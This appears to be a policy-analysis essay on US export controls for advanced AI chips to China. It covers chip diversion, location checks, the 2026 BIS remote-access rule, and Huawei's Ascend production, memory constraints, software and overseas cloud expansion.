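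Megaspeed is at the centre of the current scandal. US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former executive there, of spying for China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Blackwell chips turned up in late November 2026 in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told Congress that to the best of his knowledge it had not diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned earlier in November over reports of affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Nvidia is still investigating its own compliance with export controls and has set up a board committee to oversee it.

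The Shanghai discovery shows that restricted chips of the newest generation Xu wrote about have reached a data centre in China, but it is little guide to the overall scale of illegal access. His forecast can still be right if some chips arrive illegally, as long as the quantities stay small compared with what American companies install.

### Checking where a chip is

The Action Plan recommended that the government explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which Xu called "the obvious approach" to strengthening the controls.

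One method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometres apart, so a message takes at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow answer can raise suspicion but doesn't prove the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

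The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips before they leave the United States. Nvidia opposed a mandate, but said in December 2025 that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check is weak because a buyer who plans to pass the chips on will not install it.

Location checks also make legal sales harder. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, eight days after the Action Plan came out, it cited American lawmakers' calls to build tracking into exported chips. Anyone who wants to both sell chips to China and track them has to expect to lose some sales. Xu cared more about the controls than the sales, so he had less reason to mind losing them.

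### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad and use them over the internet. A location check cannot detect this, because the chips are where their owner says they are. Xu pointed out this cloud rental gap in the same post. He wrote that a large cluster of Blackwell racks could legally stand in Malaysia and that any number of companies could rent it, including some whose work Washington would object to. He found no restriction on cloud services in the Action Plan.

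The gap existed because export controls apply to goods that cross a border. A company in Beijing that rents a processor in Malaysia receives only the results of its calculations, and BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not in itself an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over such services.

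BIS then acted under the powers it already had. Its rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that changes its use after the chips arrive can also fall under the rule.

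"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s or about 300 Blackwell processors, so a data centre can provide at most four full Blackwell racks to Chinese customers. For comparison, the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million. Training took roughly two months, and would take about five with 758 chips of the same power.

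The limit will therefore slow a Chinese lab that wants to train a model abroad, and it rules out anything like the clusters that American labs use. It will restrict inference less. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, but a company that only answers customers' questions can rent a few racks in each of many unconnected places. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, and a supplier may struggle to learn who ultimately owns its customer's customers.

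Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, which is Xu's example, and to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the supplier reports the shipment, so American cloud companies can keep building in these countries. They still need a licence for the chips to provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP.

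Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips already running in Johor or Bangkok, but it can deny their owners the next generation, which few operators can do without. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and may still change the threshold.

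After Huang's return, Congress was coordinating three proposals to restrict exports of chip technology to China, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026). Huang spent much of his statement to the House committees arguing against tighter controls.

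## Can Huawei fill the gap, in Xu's view and on the evidence?

Chinese AI companies depend more and more on Huawei because Beijing is turning away the chips Nvidia can legally sell them and Washington restricts the rest. Xu wrote in an October 2024 essay that the only limit on their access to Huawei's Ascend chips was how many SMIC could make. He was right that Huawei's problem is supply, not demand. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that in 2026 Huawei raised the price of one of its newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. But SMIC's output was never the only limit. When Xu wrote, much of the silicon in Ascend chips came from TSMC in Taiwan, and the tightest limit today is memory.

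### What holds production back

A chipmaker prints circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and expensive. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans up to 2031 puts SMIC's best mass-production process, a version of 7 nanometres, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million in the same area.

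Large chips are especially hard for SMIC, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random, then:

share of chips that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work, and an H100 is slightly bigger than that. This is probably why Huawei has made its AI chips smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At Epoch's defect rate, that would raise the share of working dies from about 18 per cent to 35 per cent. But the smaller dies make a weaker chip. The 950 has a TPP of 8,000, about half the H100's and less than the 910C's.

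Huawei was able to use big dies in the 910C partly because TSMC had made so many of them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that TSMC made nearly three million in 2023 and 2024, although US rules forbade it to make them for Huawei. Two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, acted as Huawei's proxies, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Three million dies are enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, so Ascend sales in those years are a poor guide to what SMIC can make.

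The memory shortage began in December 2024, seven weeks after Xu's essay, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to make it in quantity. Huawei therefore sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that China can already make, and it processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little rereading of the model. The 950DT has the scarce fast memory and generates the answer.

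### How much computing power Huawei makes

CFR estimated that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, then 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures come from a deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggest. In CFR's middle case, Huawei's output is below 3 per cent of Nvidia's and falls to 1 per cent by 2027.

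| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, generous case | 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| CFR, generous case | 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| CFR, generous case | 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, median | 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, so CFR's generous case for that year was realistic. Epoch's estimate for 2026 lies between CFR's two cases. CFR's middle case therefore underestimated the number of chips, but Nvidia's chips are so much better that Huawei's share is still tiny, only 6 per cent even at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error. These ratios do not measure the gap between the two countries, because not all of Nvidia's output is available to American companies and Huawei isn't China's only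 chip designer.

Whether Huawei can fill the gap depends on which Nvidia chips it has to replace. The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch's figure for 2026 have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, almost six times that of the million H20s Nvidia sold to China in 2024. But their combined memory speed is about 3.9 million terabytes per second, slightly less than that of a million H20s. Huawei can therefore roughly replace a year of H20s for writing answers, which depends on memory speed, and more than replace them for work that depends on computing power. It cannot come close to replacing what China might have bought without the controls. CFR considered a scenario in which three million H200s went to China in 2026, and these would have had more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output.

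Huawei's position may worsen once the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI estimates that Ascends with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory would amount to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power through 2028. That scenario excludes chips like the 950PR, which make up half of the 2026 total. If every Ascend whose memory China can make is included, the 2026 share is about 2 per cent.

Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that at its September 2026 conference, Huawei split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two chips and moved the training version up by three quarters, to early 2027. Under Huawei's 2025 plan, the 960 has twice the computing power of the 950, which would put it level with the H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. It also has twice the memory, so if Huawei is short of memory, an earlier 960 gives it better chips without much more computing power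 in total. Huawei also conceded at the conference that it could not keep up with demand.

### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Huawei compensates for less powerful chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, told customers in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Eric Xu, 2025) that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing processes for a relatively long time, so Huawei had to base its designs on the processes available to it. The system it launched that year links 384 Ascend 910Cs, more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell processors, and delivers about 1.7 times as much computing power.

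The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Eric Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of a single rack of Nvidia's next generation. But a data centre can install as many Nvidia racks as it can power, and about 23 current Blackwell racks would match the SuperPoD. Huawei also cannot build many SuperPoDs, since Epoch estimates it will make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full systems.

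A SuperPoD connects thousands of chips with fast links. In a Blackwell rack, every processor can exchange data with every other simultaneously at full speed. Huawei cannot do that for 8,192 chips, so it groups 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be busy. This design suits models made up of many small "experts", of which only a few are used for each piece of text, provided that the software keeps most of the traffic local. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check how well the SuperPoD works.

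### Leaving CUDA

The software has to come from Huawei too. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that relies on Nvidia's CUDA to run the work. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is called CANN, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that Huawei maintains this adapter outside PyTorch's main code. PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against the adapter, so a PyTorch update can break it. One intern who had spent months programming Ascends called it "a road full of pitfalls", partly because few people had posted solutions online.

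Running a finished model on Ascends is easier than training one. Developers can train a model on Nvidia chips and save it in a standard format, so engineers only have to make the finished model work on Huawei's hardware. The leading Chinese labs still divide the work this way. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but it could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

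For inference, DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip by Epoch's estimate. On paper, the chips will have the computing power of about 32,000 Blackwell processors.

Kevin Xu pointed out on ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's engineers are good at working "below CUDA", programming Nvidia's chips more directly to get better performance. McMahon, who thanks Xu for comments on a draft, thinks similar work could make Ascends faster. That skill did not prevent R2's training run from failing. But McMahon suggests that AI could do much of the optimisation, and coding models have improved a great deal since.

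### Do the controls help Huawei?

Opponents of the controls think Washington is helping Huawei solve these problems. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips pushes China to develop its own more effectively. Chinese companies that used to prefer American chips now design products for Chinese ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America*.

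Huawei has gained customers. In an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. The research firm IDC still puts Nvidia ahead, by 34 per cent to 28, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC's estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own reports of almost no data-centre sales in China, so the two are probably counting different things. On either account, Nvidia has lost most of its lead.

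Huawei already wanted to make AI chips before the United States cut it off from American technology, and it released its first Ascend in 2018. The later chip controls gave it buyers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. This drawback of the policy will grow as Huawei's software improves.

The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, but the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many Huawei can supply. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip bans, accepts much of this in *Export controls chip away US AI leadership* (2025). It argues that chip controls are speeding up China's rise, but calls the allied restrictions on advanced chipmaking tools a far better way to slow China down. Rhodium Group also thinks the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but considered it too early in July 2025 to call them a failure.

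The self-reliance argument is strongest for memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the silicon it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the total gap:

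2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would halve its gap with Nvidia in two years but still produce only a hundredth of Nvidia's computing power. China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but SMIC's old machines offset much of the gain.

Huawei hopes to get around those machines by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It is starting with phone chips because both layers have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At Epoch's illustrative defect rate, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. The first Ascend chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits.

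### Controls on tools, and on the parts inside them

Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond such layers together. SMIC can still get foreign companies to service its DUV machines. China is also trying to build its own lithography machines, which require imported parts.

The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended controls on those parts, which it called sub-systems. In *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, Kevin Xu called this "an aggressive extension of the export control regime". He explained that China could already buy almost none of the advanced machines, so the new controls would make it harder for China to build its own. He thought they would be quite an escalation just as trade talks were going better, but noted that the plan only recommended them. The controls would have little effect on Ascend production for years, since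 Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Congress has since taken up the MATCH Act, which could hurt SMIC much sooner. The bill would target immersion DUV machines, which SMIC needs for its 7-nanometre chips, and support for equipment already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If allies did not adopt comparable restrictions within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Supporters have attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which the Dutch trade minister says makes it much more likely to pass.

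The Netherlands is trying to have it removed, because ASML would lose business in China. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The tool controls have worked largely through allied cooperation. An American ban on ASML's servicing would slow SMIC, but it could also make the Dutch less willing to help with the next restriction.

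### Huawei abroad

Kevin Xu has long been interested in Huawei's sales outside China. His essay *Huawei's Global AI Ambition* (2025) is for subscribers only, but he has described the sales strategy publicly. Huawei packages its hardware with leading Chinese models, such as those of Zhipu (now Z.ai), and offers the bundle to customers as "AI in a box". Xu wrote that the Action Plan's "full-stack AI export packages" made him chuckle because they were more or less the same idea.

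In 2023, Xu joked that American diplomats would end up doing "pre-sales" for American cloud companies. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 then directed embassies in the Western Hemisphere to look for government contracts that American companies could win, and called for pushing out foreign companies that build infrastructure in the region. Xu wrote in Interconnected that month that Latin America might be the strategy's first big test, because Huawei was ahead.

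He measured this by counting availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power and networks, so that a failure in one does not stop the others. In July 2023 Huawei Cloud had nine, with two each in Brazil, Chile, Peru and Mexico, and one in Argentina. Google had the most of any American company, with three each in Brazil and Chile. By December 2025 Huawei had added two in Mexico and one in Brazil, bringing its total to twelve, while Google had opened its first group of data centres in Mexico.

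The count shows where Huawei has customers and buildings, but not how much AI it can run there, since most cloud servers have no AI chips. In December 2025, CFR found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Customers abroad must also consider US law, because BIS issued guidance in 2025 that using Ascends would violate US export controls.

Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Washington moved in November 2026 to require licences for American chips bound for Malaysia, which could make Huawei's Ascend chips more attractive there. But HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports from the company's September conference that Huawei keeps its Ascend chips mainly for customers in China and plans few exports.
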